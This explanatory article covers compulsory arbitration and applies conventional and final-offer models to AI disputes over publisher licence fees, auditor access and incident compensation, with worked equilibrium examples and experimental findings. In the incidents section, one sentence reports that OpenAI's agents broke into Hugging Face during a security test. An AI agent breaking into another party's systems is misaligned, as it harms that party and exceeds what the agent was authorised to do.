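# Compulsory arbitration for disputes between AI developers and the people they affect

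## What compulsory arbitration is and where it could apply to AI

Compulsory arbitration lets one party to a dispute, or the state, require that a neutral arbitrator settle it. The arbitrator hears both sides and makes a binding decision, called an award. Governments have used compulsory arbitration mostly to set the pay of workers whom the law forbids to strike, such as police officers and firefighters. Lawmakers have since applied it to other negotiations, including those over what online platforms pay for news, and some now propose using it to set what AI developers pay publishers.

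Denmark has a dispute of the kind these proposals address. Almost all Danish news publishers negotiate through one body, the DPCMO, which wants OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to pay for using their articles. In *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*, the body's director, Rønde (2026), writes that OpenAI declined to negotiate in any meaningful way. In February 2025 the Danish Minister for Culture appointed a mediator, who could help the parties talk but could not decide anything for them. OpenAI refused to take part, and the mediator stepped down. But a company spokesperson quoted by Kroet (2025), in *Danish publishers sue OpenAI after failing to strike rights deal*, said that OpenAI had held direct talks and as a result did not use the members' content for search results or training. The publishers say OpenAI told them in those talks that it "would not prioritise Denmark".

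So the publishers went to court, which is slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. The three companies filed their arguments for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) only in September 2026, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) put a possible trial in the following year. The publishers were still waiting for the ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the Danish minister had been able to appoint an arbitrator instead of a mediator, the arbitrator could have issued an award against OpenAI even if the company had stayed away.

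### The two forms

Suppose an employer offers a 3% pay rise and the union demands 7%. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may award any figure. It will usually fall between the two, though Downie (1979) notes in *The Behavioural, Economic and Institutional Effects of Compulsory Interest Arbitration* that it could in theory lie outside them. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must pick either 3% or 7%.

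An arbitrator's preferred award is the one they would make if free to choose any outcome. If it is 5.5%, a conventional arbitrator awards 5.5%, while a final-offer arbitrator who takes the nearer offer awards the union's 7%, which is 1.5 points away, rather than the employer's 3%, which is 2.5 points away. If the union had asked for 9%, the employer's 3% would have been nearer, and the arbitrator would have awarded that. If the employer had offered 4.5% against the union's 7%, the award would have been 4.5%. Arbitrators do mostly choose the nearer offer. *Final offer arbitration and the State Sector Act* (Geare, 1988) describes an experiment in which researchers who knew arbitrators' preferred awards could predict their final-offer choices in just under 90% of cases.

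Each side therefore has a reason to move its offer towards the preferred award, which it can only estimate. This movement of the two offers towards each other is called convergence. In the standard models, the offers stop short of meeting because a more moderate offer is more likely to win but worth less to the side making it if it wins.

Most disputes involve more than one issue, such as pay and weekly hours. Under whole-package selection, the arbitrator chooses one side's complete offer, so a union with the more reasonable package overall may also win on hours, even if its demand there was less reasonable. Under issue-by-issue selection, the arbitrator chooses separately on each issue and can side with the union on pay and the employer on hours, which makes compromise possible again. Subbarao (1978), in *Final-Offer-Selection VS Last-Offer-by-Issue. Systems of Arbitration*, points out that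 the arbitrator may also assemble a mixture that one side likes even less than the other's full offer.

Arbitrators rely on comparables, the prices or terms in similar deals. In the firefighters' pay dispute that Subbarao wrote for a laboratory experiment, the negotiators received the salaries of firefighters in other cities, police officers and building workers, along with the cost of living and the city's ability to pay. For news content, the obvious comparables are OpenAI's deals with individual papers such as the Guardian and Le Monde, provided that the arbitrator can see the prices.

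### Why Carl Stevens proposed final offers

The American economist Carl Stevens made the case for final-offer arbitration in a 1966 article on whether compulsory arbitration is compatible with bargaining. A strike costs both sides money, so the threat of one makes a party concede once it expects disagreeing to cost more than agreeing. A law that bans strikes removes that pressure. Stevens argued that arbitration could restore it if the parties also had reason to avoid going to the arbitrator.

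Conventional arbitration seemed to give the parties too little reason to settle. If they expect the arbitrator to split the difference, a union that comes down from 7% to 6% against an offer of 3% lowers the expected award from 5% to 4.5% and gets nothing in return. Both sides therefore hold back concessions, which is called the chilling effect. Critics also feared a dependency effect ("narcotic effect" in the older literature), in which using arbitration once makes the parties more likely to use it again. The US Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, warned in 1964 that bargainers would turn to arbitration as an easy way to avoid the work of negotiating.

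Final offers were meant to frighten the parties out of both habits. An admirer whom Geare quotes called the procedure "the hydrogen bomb poised above the bargaining table", so terrible that nobody would use it. Conciliation boards in British industries had used it occasionally from the 1860s, earlier than its advocates supposed, and it was the arbitrators who objected. Geare considers final-offer arbitration plainly inferior as a way of finding a good award, because a conventional arbitrator can choose either side's offer or anything else. Its whole justification is that it makes the parties settle, so its supporters ought to prefer whole packages to issue-by-issue selection, since the parties risk more.

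Geare also doubts that arbitrators split the difference. If they did so mechanically, an employer who wanted to pay 6% and faced a demand for 28% would propose a 16% pay cut, and nobody does that. (Geare's own figure is a 22% cut, but that would give a midpoint of 3%.) Awards may sit near the middle because each side places its offer at a similar distance from the award it expects. This objection weakens the case for a chilling effect but doesn't remove it, since a concession still worsens the award for the side that makes it if arbitrators give the offers some weight.

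The more exact version of Stevens's argument concerns the settlement range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to going to arbitration (economists say "contract zone"). Farber and Katz (1977), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, showed how uncertainty creates one. Suppose both sides expect an award of 5%. The union dislikes risk and would take a certain 4.6% instead; the employer, also wary, would pay a certain 5.3%. Any deal between 4.6% and 5.3% then beats arbitration for both. In general, for two sides *a* (the union) and *b* (the employer),

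width of the range = (*E*<sub>b</sub> − *E*<sub>a</sub>) + ½(*r*<sub>a</sub>*σ*<sub>a</sub>² + *r*<sub>b</sub>*σ*<sub>b</sub>²)

where *E* is the award in the union's favour that each side expects, *σ*² is how uncertain each side is about it, and *r* is how strongly each dislikes risk. If the union expects 5.5% and the employer 4.5%, the first bracket is −1. With the same dislike of risk as before, the union now holds out for at least 5.1%, the employer will pay at most 4.8%, and there is no range. More uncertainty widens the range only if dislike of risk outweighs any taste for it. Farber and Katz thought that an employer who can blame a bad award on the arbitrator, and take the credit for a good one, might even enjoy the gamble.

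The dispute rate is the share of negotiations that end in arbitration instead of an agreement. *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1987) reports a rate of roughly 15% to 30% in American states with compulsory arbitration of public pay, with no notable difference between states using conventional arbitration and states using final offers. That similarity does not fit well with Stevens's argument for final offers. The overall rate does not fit well with predictions that bargaining would die, and neither does Downie's report that about a third of police and firefighter bargaining pairs in Pennsylvania never received an award in the law's first years. The dependency effect is harder to measure, because pairs that go to arbitration again and again may just be quarrelsome.

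### Interest disputes and rights disputes

An interest dispute is about what future terms should be, while a rights dispute is about what existing law or contracts require. ("Interest" here means a stake in the outcome.) The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work from the UN's labour agency, classes disputes over the application or interpretation of legal rights as rights disputes. For example, whether a worker was owed overtime last March is a rights dispute, while what the overtime rate should be next year is an interest dispute.

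In a rights dispute, the arbitrator applies an existing text, as a court would, perhaps faster. In an interest dispute, no text settles the question, so the arbitrator has to judge what is reasonable from comparables and whatever criteria the law lists. A Canadian government task force, quoted by Downie, objected in 1968 that making parties arbitrate the meaning of an agreement they signed differs from imposing terms to which they never consented. New Zealand's Labour Relations Act of 1987 drew the same distinction. It banned strikes over rights disputes and sent those disputes to a Labour Court. It allowed most strikes over interest disputes and let those disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agreed.

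The distinction also affects which form of arbitration to use. Final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, is a tolerable way to set a price, since many prices would be defensible, but a poor way to decide whether someone broke the law, because the arbitrator might have to adopt a reading of the statute that they think is wrong. It could still be used to set the sum owed once a court has found a breach or a party has admitted one.

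The arbitration clauses in companies' terms of service mostly concern rights disputes, and they depend on consent, whereas compulsory arbitration rests on a statute. Bloom and Cavanagh note that unless the law compels arbitration, the parties must agree to it jointly, either when the dispute arises or in advance. Customers agree in advance when they sign up under terms the company drafted. The clause typically keeps them out of court, but it does not bind people who never accepted the terms, such as a publisher whose articles a developer's crawler copied. Compulsory arbitration can force an unwilling company to take part. The statute may also let only one side compel arbitration. Under Canada's 1967 law on federal employees, the union chose before each round of bargaining whether an unresolved dispute would go to arbitration or to a possible strike, and the government had to accept the choice.

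A compulsory arbitration statute has to define whom it covers. Some cover a whole class of employers, while others depend on designation, a government decision that makes a named company subject to the law, as in Australia's news bargaining code of 2021. Either way, the company still has a fallback, meaning what it gets without a deal or an award, and this may include leaving the market. OpenAI used a mild version of the fallback in Denmark when it agreed in June 2024 to remove the publishers' articles from its training sets.

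The analogy with labour disputes weakens here. A strike hurts both sides, so arbitration replaces a pressure that already existed. A publisher that blocks a developer's crawler may do the developer very little harm, particularly if a model has already learned from the articles. Compulsory arbitration would then give the weaker side bargaining power it never had. That may well be the purpose, but it is a larger step than replacing an existing pressure.

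### Three AI disputes

**Use of data and content.** Publishers, authors and others who own text, images or data are in dispute with developers who train models on that material or use it to answer questions. They disagree over control of the material and a share of the revenue. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes publishers as signing deals, suing or, more recently, negotiating together. The DPCMO negotiated collectively and got interim licences from Google, Bing and other search engines, but not from OpenAI (Rønde 2025). A developer can stop using the content, or keep using it and defend the lawsuit. Whether OpenAI infringed Danish copyright when it trained on articles up to the summer of 2024 is a rights dispute, while the fee for next year's use is an interest dispute. The two are connected, because if a court ruled that training needs no permission,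 publishers would have nothing to license for training. Two federal courts in California have already treated training as fair use, an American defence for some unlicensed copying, though the Times argues that those decisions do not fit its case. An arbitration law might have to create a right to payment before anyone could arbitrate the amount.

**Auditors' access to models.** Outside auditors test AI models for dangerous abilities or faulty safeguards. They want early access, time, internal records, and freedom to publish what they find. Developers worry about trade secrets, security and delayed releases. Unless a law or contract already grants the access, this is an interest dispute. It involves many linked issues and little money, so whether the arbitrator chooses between whole packages or decides issue by issue matters more than it would in a fee dispute. If talks fail, the auditor can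 test the public product from outside or decline the work, and the developer can release the model anyway. Much of the harm from that outcome falls on the public, which is not a party to the talks.

**Compensation after incidents.** When an AI system causes damage, the victim wants payment and the developer wants to limit it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and in November California sued the company, as Cedar News' *Californien sagsøger OpenAI* (2026) reported. A victim with a contract with the developer can claim under it, but anyone else generally has to prove in court that the developer was at fault and caused the loss. The developer can offer a settlement or wait. This is mainly a rights dispute, and only the question of how much to pay resembles the pay example.

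### What to ask of each case

An arbitration scheme can be judged partly by whether the parties settle, which the dispute rate roughly measures, though a low rate is less clearly good than the literature assumes. Farber and Katz remark that people prefer a procedure that is seldom used "for reasons which are not entirely clear", and Geare thinks nobody has proved that negotiated terms are better than arbitrated ones. Whether the offers converge matters too, because if they stay far apart, a final-offer arbitrator has to impose one of two extreme outcomes. To judge who gains, the terms reached under an arbitration law should be compared with those the parties would have reached without it. Counting wins and losses at hearings misses most of the law's effect, because each side bargains with the likely award in mind, which changes even the deals reached without an arbitrator. It also matters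 whether the stronger side can leave. A city cannot stop employing police officers because it dislikes an award, but an AI developer may be able to do without one country's news.

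## A licence-fee dispute worked through: do final offers converge?

Suppose an AI developer wants a one-year licence to a newspaper publisher's archive, and the two cannot agree on the fee. The law requires them to use final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure without seeing the other's, and the developer must take the licence at whichever figure the arbitrator picks. Neither side knows the arbitrator's preferred award, but both believe it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $10m and a standard deviation of $2m, which gives it about a two-in-three chance of falling between $8m and $12m. For now, assume that both sides care only about the expected fee, not about risk.

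### Where the offers end up

Let *d* be the developer's offer and *p* the publisher's. Because the arbitrator takes the nearer offer, the developer wins whenever the preferred award falls below the midpoint between the two, and the publisher wins otherwise. If *F* is the probability that the preferred award falls below the midpoint, the expected fee is

*d* × *F* + *p* × (1 − *F*)

The publisher wants this to be as large as possible. Raising its ask by a dollar brings in a dollar whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*. But the midpoint also moves up by fifty cents, and the developer now wins if the preferred award lies in that fifty-cent strip. The probability of that is ½*f*, where *f* is the density of the preferred award at the midpoint (the probability per dollar there), and it costs the publisher the whole difference between the offers. At the publisher's best ask,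 the gain equals the loss:

1 − *F* = ½(*p* − *d*)*f*

The developer faces the same trade-off in reverse, which gives

*F* = ½(*p* − *d*)*f*

The right-hand sides are identical, so *F* and 1 − *F* must both be one half. The midpoint is therefore the median, *m*, and the offers differ by 1/*f*(*m*), with each lying half that distance from *m*. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, reached this result independently. For a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the density at the median is 1/(*σ*√(2π)), which is about 0.2 per million dollars here. The developer therefore offers about $7.5m and the publisher asks for about $12.5m, a gap of roughly 2.5 standard deviations.

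This is how the publisher would do with other asks if the developer offered $7.5m:

| Publisher's ask | Chance of winning | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 73% | $9.33m |
| $11m | 65% | $9.76m |
| $12.5m | 50% | $10.00m |
| $14m | 35% | $9.80m |
| $16m | 19% | $9.12m |

Early advocates of final offers expected them to converge. One predicted, in a passage that Brams and Merrill quoted and rejected, that the parties would come "so close together that they would almost inevitably find their own settlement". But the closer the offers are, the less a party loses if the arbitrator picks the other side's. If the offers were $9m and $11m, raising the publisher's ask by $100,000 would gain it $50,000 on average. It would also make the publisher one percentage point more likely to lose, but losing would cost it only $2m, so the expected loss is $20,000. The developer gains in the same way by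 offering less, so both sides would keep moving apart until the expected loss from another $100,000 also reached $50,000, which happens at $7.5m and $12.5m.

The gap between the offers grows in proportion to the parties' uncertainty about the arbitrator's preferred award. With a standard deviation of $1m, the offers would be $8.75m and $11.25m, and with $4m they would be about $5m and $15m. If both sides knew the preferred award exactly, they would both offer it. Prices in similar licences therefore matter a great deal, because an arbitrator who can see them is easier to predict. Brams and Merrill found that the offers lie at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions.

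The award is equally likely to be $7.5m or $12.5m. On average, it differs from the arbitrator's own figure by about $1.3m. A conventional arbitrator could award their own figure, which would lie between the two offers 79% of the time.

The calculation so far shows only that neither side gains from a small change of offer. For the offers to be an equilibrium, neither side can gain from a large change, and that depends on the shape of the distribution. *Intrinsic Gap and Final-Double-Offer Arbitration* (Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues, 1992) restates the Brams–Merrill conditions for this. Roughly, the density must not climb steeply on either side of the median, and it must fall off quickly enough in the tails that an extreme offer has little chance of being chosen. *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons, 1988) proves that the normal distribution meets these conditions.

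Final offers may not converge if the awards that arbitrators favour cluster around two separate figures, which could easily happen here. Imagine that half of all arbitrators think that training on articles needs a licence and would award $15m, while the other half doubt it and would award $5m. As long as the midpoint between the two offers stays between those figures, either side can demand more without reducing its chance of winning. Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, work through a similar case, in which two parties divide $100 and the arbitrator favours giving one of them either $25 or $75. They report an earlier result by the game theorist Marc Kilgour that, without limits on the offers, no fixed pair of offers is stable. If the rules confine offers to between $0 and $100, each side asks for the full $100. A legislature that wanted sensible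 final offers on licence fees would do well to settle first whether training on articles needs a licence.

### Caution, costs and the settlement range

Most publishers would prefer a certain $10m to a coin toss between $7.5m and $12.5m. Suppose each side would pay about $240,000 to avoid a coin toss that would win or lose it $1m. Armstrong (2004) solves a case with the same proportions in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*. When that solution is scaled to the licence, the offers move closer together, to about $8.7m and $11.3m, and both sides would prefer any settlement between about $9.6m and $10.4m to arbitration. This settlement range is much narrower than the gap between the offers, so arbitrated fees should be more extreme than negotiated ones.

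With a cautious publisher and a risk-neutral developer, the same equations give an ask of about $10.5m and an offer of about $7.2m. The developer offers less than it would to a risk-neutral publisher because it knows that the cautious one is afraid of losing. The publisher wins 72% of the time, but the expected fee is $9.6m, and the publisher would accept as little as $8.9m to avoid the hearing. Every deal that both sides prefer to arbitration is below $10m. This is Farber's result that the more risk-averse side submits the more reasonable offer and does worse in settlements. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2021) estimates the same pattern for New Jersey's police and fire unions, whose caution raised arbitrated pay but lowered pay overall. A small publisher that depends on the fee is probably the more cautious side in a dispute with a large developer.

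If arbitration would also cost each side $500,000 in lawyers and experts, and neither minds risk, the publisher would accept anything above $9.5m and the developer would pay anything up to $10.5m. This $1m range equals their combined costs. Deck and colleagues point out that the range is the same whichever procedure follows, as long as the expected award doesn't change. In theory such parties always settle, since each would waste $500,000 by going on.

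Optimism is the usual explanation for why some disputes don't settle. Suppose the publisher believes that the median is $11m and the developer believes it is $9m. After costs, the publisher wants at least $10.5m and the developer will pay at most $9.5m, so there is no settlement range. Zeng and colleagues show that if the case goes to a hearing and each side prepares for the worst its opponent might do, each sets its offer relative to its own median. The offers would be $13.5m and $6.5m, which are $7m apart instead of the $5m if both sides agreed on the median. They also find that, without arbitration costs or risk aversion, the range disappears whenever both sides are optimistic, in both conventional and final-offer arbitration.

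Stevens expected final offers to frighten the parties into settling, and we can test this in the licence dispute. If a conventional arbitrator ignores the offers, both sides are as cautious as above, and costs are left out, the previous section's formula gives a settlement range of $9m to $11m. This $2m range is wider than the roughly $0.7m range under final offers because conventional arbitration exposes the parties to rare but very high or very low awards, whereas under final offers they can protect themselves by moderating what they submit. Final offers give the wider range only if the parties are much less cautious, unwilling to pay more than about $50,000 to avoid the $1m coin toss. Final-offer arbitration therefore does not always put more pressure on the parties to settle than conventional arbitration does, and the pressure it adds is smallest for the most risk-averse parties.

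### The same dispute under conventional arbitration

A conventional arbitrator who ignored the offers would award $10m on average, whatever the two sides asked for. Research suggests that real arbitrators give the offers some weight. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, model the award as a weighted average of the arbitrator's own figure and the parties' offers. They suggest that arbitrators avoid awards that look unreasonable to either side because they want both sides to accept them as arbitrators in future cases.

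If the arbitrator gives half the weight to the midpoint of the offers and half to their own preferred award, every extra $1m on the publisher's ask adds $250,000 to the fee. When the offers are $7.5m and $12.5m, raising the ask to $20m lifts the average fee from $10m to $11.9m. The developer then offers nothing, which brings the average back to $10m, and the publisher replies by asking for $40m. Armstrong proves that this process never ends, however cautious the parties are, because a higher ask moves the award by a known amount and adds no risk.

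No real publisher behaves like this, so the model must leave something out. Farber and Bazerman's refinement, in which arbitrators give less weight to offers that are far apart, does not stop the exaggeration between parties who don't mind risk. Suppose the offers are $5m and $15m, the arbitrator's own figure is expected to be $10m, and the offers get 20% of the weight. If the publisher goes to $17m, the midpoint rises from $10m to $11m, and the expected fee rises by $160,000 even if the weight on the offers drops to 16%. The drop in weight does not itself lower the fee, because the old midpoint was the same as the arbitrator's expected figure. The parties keep moving apart for as long as the arbitrator gives the offers any weight.

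A penalty on the side with the unreasonable offer does stop the offers from moving apart. Suppose the arbitrator disregards any offer more than $3m from the preferred award, averages the offers that remain, and uses the preferred award if none remain. A publisher that raises its ask now risks having it thrown out, which would leave only the developer's low figure. The offers stop at about $7.5m and $12.5m, almost exactly where final-offer arbitration put them. The results are similar because under both procedures each side has to weigh a better price against a greater chance of ending up with the other side's figure.

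Gibbons warns that if arbitrators split the difference between reasonable offers and punish unreasonable ones, the parties will submit only reasonable ones. The records will then show arbitrators splitting the difference every time, but not the threat that keeps the offers reasonable. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, shares Geare's doubt that awards near the middle are evidence of splitting the difference.

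### What the arbitrator can learn from the offers

In the models so far, an arbitrator who considers the offers does so out of politeness or self-interest. Gibbons gives a better reason, which is that the parties know things about the deal that the arbitrator doesn't. In a licence dispute, they may both know how often the developer's product draws on the archive, while the arbitrator sees only comparable licences and the results of a short inquiry.

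In this example, there are three pieces of evidence about the right fee, each with an error of about $2m. The comparables, which everyone can see, suggest $10m, the parties' private knowledge suggests $12m, and the arbitrator's inquiry suggests $9m. The best estimate is the average of all three, $10.33m. The parties have seen only the first two, so they estimate $11m, and in Gibbons's equilibrium they place their offers evenly around that figure, at about $7.9m and $14.1m. The arbitrator infers from the $11m midpoint that the parties' private evidence is $12m, and so also reaches $10.33m. This is closer to the developer's offer, so the developer wins.

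If the publisher asked for $1m more to mislead the arbitrator, the midpoint between the offers would rise by $0.5m. The arbitrator would overvalue the archive, but the estimate would rise by only $0.33m because it depends only partly on the parties' evidence. The estimate would then be further below the midpoint than before, and the publisher would be less likely to win. This is why the offers are honest on average, even though each is exaggerated.

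Better information would not make the offers meet, even if the parties knew the right fee exactly. The arbitrator could then infer that fee from the midpoint of their offers but could not award it, because the procedure requires choosing one of the two offers. Both would be equally far from the right fee, so the arbitrator's own inquiry would decide between them, even though it would add no evidence about the fee. Since the parties could not predict the inquiry's result, they would still place their offers $2.5m above and below the right fee.

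Under conventional arbitration the offers have no direct effect on the fee, so they can be uninformative. Gibbons finds an equilibrium in which the arbitrator ignores them, and others in which they reveal everything the parties know. In the revealing equilibria, the arbitrator works out what each offer implies about the parties' shared evidence. The arbitrator believes the two implied claims if they agree, and otherwise investigates and rules heavily against the side whose claim looks worse. The theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur. Kong and colleagues estimate that in New Jersey arbitrators learned more from the offers under final-offer arbitration, but that conventional awards were still closer to the fair wage.

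All of this assumes that the two sides have the same private knowledge. Gibbons admits that this is doubtful even for an employer and a union that have worked together for years. In a licence dispute it may be false, since the developer has the usage logs and the publisher usually does not. The midpoint of the offers would then mix the developer's knowledge with the publisher's guess. An arbitrator would learn more by ordering the developer to disclose the logs.

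### Attempts to make the offers meet

Rabow (1985), in *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, objected that the Brams–Merrill result depends on how the arbitrator behaves. With a different model of the arbitrator, Rabow argued, final-offer arbitration is very effective, so arbitrators may be able to adopt strategies that make it work. Even in the standard model, an arbitrator who gave the parties a preliminary view, and so cut their uncertainty from $2m to $0.5m, would bring the offers to about $9.4m and $10.6m. The timing of offers also matters. In Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, the sides take turns making offers and can accept each other's, and the arbitrator favours the offer that gives the larger product of the two sides' gains. This produces the same result as the standard theory of bargaining by alternating offers.

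Iowa has used a version of the preliminary view in disputes involving public employees. A first arbitrator proposes a settlement, and if the parties reject it, a second arbitrator may choose either side's offer or the proposal. If the proposal were $10m and the licence offers stayed at $7.5m and $12.5m, the second arbitrator would choose the proposal about 47% of the time, so an extreme offer would win less often.

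Armstrong considers an award rule that sets the fee at twice the closer offer minus the farther one. This shrinks the gap between the licence offers to a third, with the developer at $9.2m and the publisher at $10.8m. But the possible fees are the same as under ordinary final-offer arbitration. If the developer's offer is closer, the fee is twice $9.2m minus $10.8m, which is $7.5m using the unrounded offers, and if the publisher's is closer it is $12.5m. The gap between offers is therefore not a reliable measure of how moderate a procedure is.

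Combined arbitration does change the outcome. Brams and Merrill (1986), in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, proposed that the arbitrator choose the offer nearer the preferred award if that award lies between the two offers, and otherwise impose the preferred award. With offers of $7.5m and $12.5m, a preferred award of $9m gives a fee of $7.5m, while a preferred award of $14m gives $14m. When the preferred award is above the publisher's ask, raising the ask gains the publisher nothing, because it gets the preferred award anyway. Raising its ask by $100,000 therefore brings in about $39,500 on average, instead of $50,000 under final-offer arbitration, and still costs $50,000 in lost cases. Both sides do better by moderating, and in equilibrium both offer $10m. Brams and Merrill prove this for a distribution of preferred awards with a single peak that is symmetric about its median.

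The incentive gets very weak as the offers approach each other, though. With offers of $9.5m and $10.5m, raising the ask by $100,000 gains about $9,870 and costs $9,970, a difference a real negotiator would hardly notice. Armstrong notes that the settlement range also shrinks to a single point if the offers meet, because no risk is left to avoid. The parties would then have only the cost of the hearing as a reason to settle beforehand.

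*An amendment to final-offer arbitration* (Zeng, 2003) proposes a different rule. The side whose offer is nearer the arbitrator's preferred award still wins, but the fee differs from that award by as much as the loser's offer did, in the winner's favour. Suppose the developer offers $9m and the publisher asks for $12m. If the preferred award is $11m, the publisher wins, and because the developer's offer was $2m too low, the fee is $13m. If the preferred award is $10m, the developer wins, and because the publisher's offer was $2m too high, the fee is $8m.

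The winner's own offer has no effect on the price, so exaggerating it brings no benefit, just as a bidder gains nothing by bidding below their true value in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest price. If the developer offered $10m and the publisher asked for $12m, the publisher would lose 69% of the time and receive about $8.6m on average overall. If the publisher also asked for $10m, the fee would be $10m. The offers meet at the expected award, and Deck and colleagues point out that this holds even for the two-peaked distributions that cause problems for ordinary final-offer arbitration. But the fee can be dangerously high if the parties don't behave as the theory predicts. If they submitted $7.5m and $12.5m out of habit and the preferred award were $13m, the developer would owe $18.5m, which is $6m more than the publisher had asked for.

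Neither repair removes optimism, which is probably the more important cause of disputes. To address this, Zeng and colleagues suggest that each side submit two figures, its offer and its estimate of the preferred award. If the two estimates conflict, the side with the better estimate gets its own offer. If they are compatible, the side whose offer is closer to its own estimate wins. This makes the worst outcome of arbitration worse, so a settlement range can remain even when both sides are optimistic. In laboratory tests, amended arbitration produced more settlements than ordinary final offers. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) found that combined arbitration had the most disputes of the procedures it compared.

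### Two issues in one package

A real licence would cover more than one fee. Suppose the developer also wants to show extracts from the articles when it answers users' questions. Both sides believe that the arbitrator's preferred fee for extracts has a median of $4m and a standard deviation of $1m. They also believe that an arbitrator who favours a high fee for training will tend to favour a high one for extracts, with a correlation of 0.5.

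If the arbitrator decides issue by issue, the parties are playing two separate games. The training offers are $2.5m from their median, as before, and the extract offers are $1.25m from theirs. For whole packages, Powers (2018), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, treats the two fees as a point on a plane and assumes that the arbitrator chooses the package at the shorter straight-line distance from the preferred point. Each side then moves the same distance from the median on both issues:

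√(2π(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + 2*ρσ*<sub>x</sub>*σ*<sub>y</sub> + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)) / 4

where *σ*<sub>x</sub> and *σ*<sub>y</sub> are the two standard deviations and *ρ* is the correlation. Here that distance is about $1.66m. The developer offers $8.3m for training and $2.3m for extracts, and the publisher asks for $11.7m and $5.7m.

The distances are equal because the arbitrator counts a dollar the same on either issue. The publisher wants $3.3m more than the median in total, and splitting that excess evenly between the issues keeps its offer closest to the arbitrator's likely preferred point.

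Stevens warned against whole packages because the arbitrator might have to choose between two unworkable ones. Powers argues that a package instead gives both sides reason to keep every part of it reasonable, and that the greater risk pushes them to settle. The licence example supports Powers only in part. With a package, the total gap between the offers falls from $7.5m to $6.6m, but the gap on extracts, the smaller issue, grows from $2.5m to $3.3m. Each side is using a more reasonable demand on the large issue to offset a less reasonable one on extracts. The package also adds little pressure to settle, because the standard deviation of the total award rises only from about $3.2m to $3.3m, and would not rise at all if the two issues were uncorrelated.

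Powers's model also assumes that both sides put the same monetary value on each issue, but the parties to a licence often won't. The publisher may care a great deal about a link to the original article, which the developer would lose little by providing, while the developer may care more about keeping the archive in its training data for a second year. If the arbitrator chooses between whole packages, each side can make its offer more attractive by conceding what matters less to itself. An arbitrator who decides issue by issue might give the publisher the link and the developer the extra year, or the reverse, without knowing which combination is better for both sides.

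## Laboratory experiments: which form leaves more disputes unsettled

In theory, either form of arbitration can put more pressure on the parties to settle than the other, depending on how cautious and optimistic they are. Comparing places that use different forms doesn't resolve the question, because those places also differ in their arbitrators, unions and budgets. In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep the arbitrator the same and change only the rules. Most experimenters who have done this found more unsettled disputes under final-offer arbitration, the reverse of what Stevens intended.

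### One arbitrator, several sets of rules

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues replaced the arbitrator with a computer in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992). Two people bargained over how to split a sum of money, revising their demands until they agreed or ran out of time. If they did not agree, the computer drew a preferred award at random from a fixed distribution and applied the rules of conventional or final-offer arbitration. The bargainers therefore faced the same uncertainty about the arbitrator under both forms.

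Final-offer arbitration produced about 10 percentage points more disputes than conventional arbitration with the same distribution. In conventional arbitration, disputes became more common as the experimenters narrowed the distribution, which made the award easier to predict. This fits the idea that cautious people settle to avoid risk, but Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, point out that it would also fit people who enjoy a small gamble and dislike a large one.

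Disputes were much rarer in rounds with no arbitrator, where both sides lost the whole sum if they failed to agree. Ashenfelter and colleagues call this difference a chilling effect, but it isn't quite the one that worried Stevens. Arbitration led to more disputes here because it reduced what bargainers lost by failing to agree. They could not have been holding back concessions in the hope that the computer would split the difference, because its decisions did not depend on their bargaining.

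Dickinson suspected that part of the 10-point gap came from how the experimenters described the arbitrator. People in the conventional rounds saw a list of 100 past draws. People in the final-offer rounds saw pairs of past offers with the computer's choice, which hid the most extreme draws and may have made the arbitrator look more predictable than it was. Dickinson gave everyone the same list. Forty-eight pairs of students at Utah State University split $2 in each of 20 two-minute rounds, five under each of three kinds of arbitration and five with none. Conventional arbitration again left fewer disputes unsettled than final-offer arbitration, but the difference was statistically significant in some tests and not others.

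In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) put the gap at 5 to 7 points in Dickinson's 2004 and 2005 experiments and at 12 points in a 2007 experiment by Deck, Farmer and Zeng. No single result is overwhelming, but they all point the same way.

### Why final offers might leave more disputes

Neither of the usual explanations works well. In Dickinson's experiment, the two sides bargained over a number, with each point worth half a cent. The arbitrator's preferred number averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 60. The equilibrium formula from the licence dispute predicts final offers of 425 and 575, which are 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the actual offers were about that far apart on average. An even chance of 425 or 575 is riskier than a conventional award, so cautious students should have settled more often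 under final-offer arbitration.

Dickinson blamed optimism instead, but optimism explains little of the difference between the two procedures. In other sessions, students who wanted a high number expected the computer to favour 524, and those who wanted a low one expected 466. An optimist expects to win more often than not, and under final offers the winner gets the whole of their own offer. But with offers of 425 and 575, a student who expects 524 would expect to win 66% of the time and get 523 on average, one point less than under conventional arbitration. Final offers look better to this student only if the offers are further apart, such as 410 and 590, where the expected result is 528.

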